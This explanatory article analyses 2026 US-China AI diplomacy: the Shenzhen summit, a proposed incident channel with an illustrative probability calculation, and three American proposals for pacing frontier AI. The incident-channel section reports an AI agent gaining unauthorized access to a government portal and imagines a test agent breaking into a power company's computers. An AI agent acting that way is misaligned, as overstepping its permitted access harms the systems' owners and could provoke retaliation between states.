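In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the Dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A fuller version of the story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

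Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held the promised exchange. Neither Bessent's account of the trip nor Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions a session of the Dialogue, and neither government appears to have announced one by early December. The two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. There is also no sign that they have published a shared testing method or a definition of an incident.

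The main reported result was an understanding about military AI. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. But he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major operations, which would leave out many uses of AI. Xinhua reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Even if both governments intend to keep the agreement, neither can check the other's weapons, and it does not restrict the training of new models.

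The dispute over chips grew worse. By the May summit, the United States had eased some of its chip controls, including those on Nvidia's H200, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026). But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them again. The new rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect these curbs to test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

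### What an incident channel can do

If an American company were testing an AI agent and it broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might mistake this for an American attack and retaliate. If the Americans called promptly, they could explain what had happened and help shut the agent out. Such a break-in is plausible, since *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal in June 2026.

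The call helps only if the Chinese officials believe it, because a government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Suppose they begin by thinking an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect a call after 90 percent of accidents, and a false one after 30 percent of attacks. The chance that the break-in was an accident is then:

- **after a call:** (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 percent
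- **without a call:** (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5 percent

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a danger. Once governments expect a warning, its absence looks like evidence of an attack, so a company that failed to notice its own agent's break-in could make a crisis worse. The channel will work much better if AI companies have to detect incidents and report them quickly to their own governments.

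Much about the channel is still undecided. Berkowitz notes that the governments have not explained which incidents count or what each must tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It also matters whether officials already know one another when an emergency comes, so Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking beforehand.

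The channel sets no limits on AI development, so either country could report every accident and still race to AGI. It would also do little about the fear behind "Mushroom Cloud Computing", because China's leaders in that scenario are right that the United States is ahead. At the September summit, the two armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That agreement may do more than the channel to prevent a war over Taiwan.

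### Three proposals for slowing down

The main American proposals would go further, but they differ greatly in how far.

| | Who would be bound | Enforcement | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Nobody yet | None; it asks for tools that would make pacing possible | Seeks an international effort |
| Dario Amodei's plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) | Frontier AI companies under American law | Outside tests, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training | American rules first; he also supports international agreements |
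| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Anyone developing AI under American law | A legal ban and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Could not bind Chinese developers |

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Critics usually object that any such step would help the other country. Trump called fears of AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of "fearmongering" to give the United States that advantage. The accusations can't both be right, but each makes it politically harder for either country to act first.

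The letter largely avoids this objection because building the tools would not slow anyone down. If the tools worked, the two countries could slow down together, and each could check that the other was doing so. The letter's weakness is that a government could pay for the tools and never use them.

Amodei's plan would change American companies' practices much sooner. They would have to assess the risks of their models and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. When he announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

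The waiting period would use up some of the American lead. If American progress stopped during each wait and China's continued at its usual speed, a seven-month lead would be gone by the third or fourth wait. In practice the loss should be smaller, because companies could continue research with their older models and China would have fewer new American advances to copy. A law would apply to every American company, so none would fall behind a domestic rival by being careful.

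David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", accusing established companies of wanting rules their competitors can't afford to follow, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Roytburg similarly argues that a few rich companies could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have proposed. But Amodei's rules are aimed at companies at the frontier, where training is already very expensive, and officials could use them to block Anthropic's own models. The objection is strongest for newcomers trying to reach the frontier, and Congress could reduce the problem by paying for the tests.

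The third proposal, a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to a halt. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems people already use.

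A ban on superintelligence needs to cover some precursors, because a law that applied only to the finished system would come too late. But officials would find a list of traits harder to apply before training than the computing limits in the MIRI draft. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. That ban would leave most ordinary uses alone, but officials would have to decide how much AI help a company's researchers could legally use.

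China is a bigger problem for the bill than for the other proposals. If a Chinese company could catch up in about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the ban would need a matching Chinese commitment within that time. China would have less reason to offer one once American companies had stopped.

### How far this is from a verified halt

In Scher and colleagues' gradual route to a treaty, the early steps include secure communication and domestic chip tracking, and negotiated limits come later. The 2026 summits produced a plan for part of the secure communication but none of the other early steps.

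The United States and China have started with an alert system, the step that requires the least of them. Amodei suggested a different order when he spoke to the UN Security Council in September. He would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check that the others were keeping their promises, and after that a global alert system.

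Neither government is asking for a halt. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent believes the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which makes slowing down look risky. Xi has called for coordination on safety but has not publicly proposed a limit on training. China also wants more advanced chips, and a verified halt would require it to let foreigners count the ones it has.

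A domestic law like Amodei's could still help with a later agreement. A government can't truthfully declare its companies' training runs to a rival unless it knows about them, and evaluators inside the companies would report them to it. The two governments could also use the incident channel to notify each other before large training runs start. This would give each some practice in disclosing what its AI companies were doing, though it would not slow either country.
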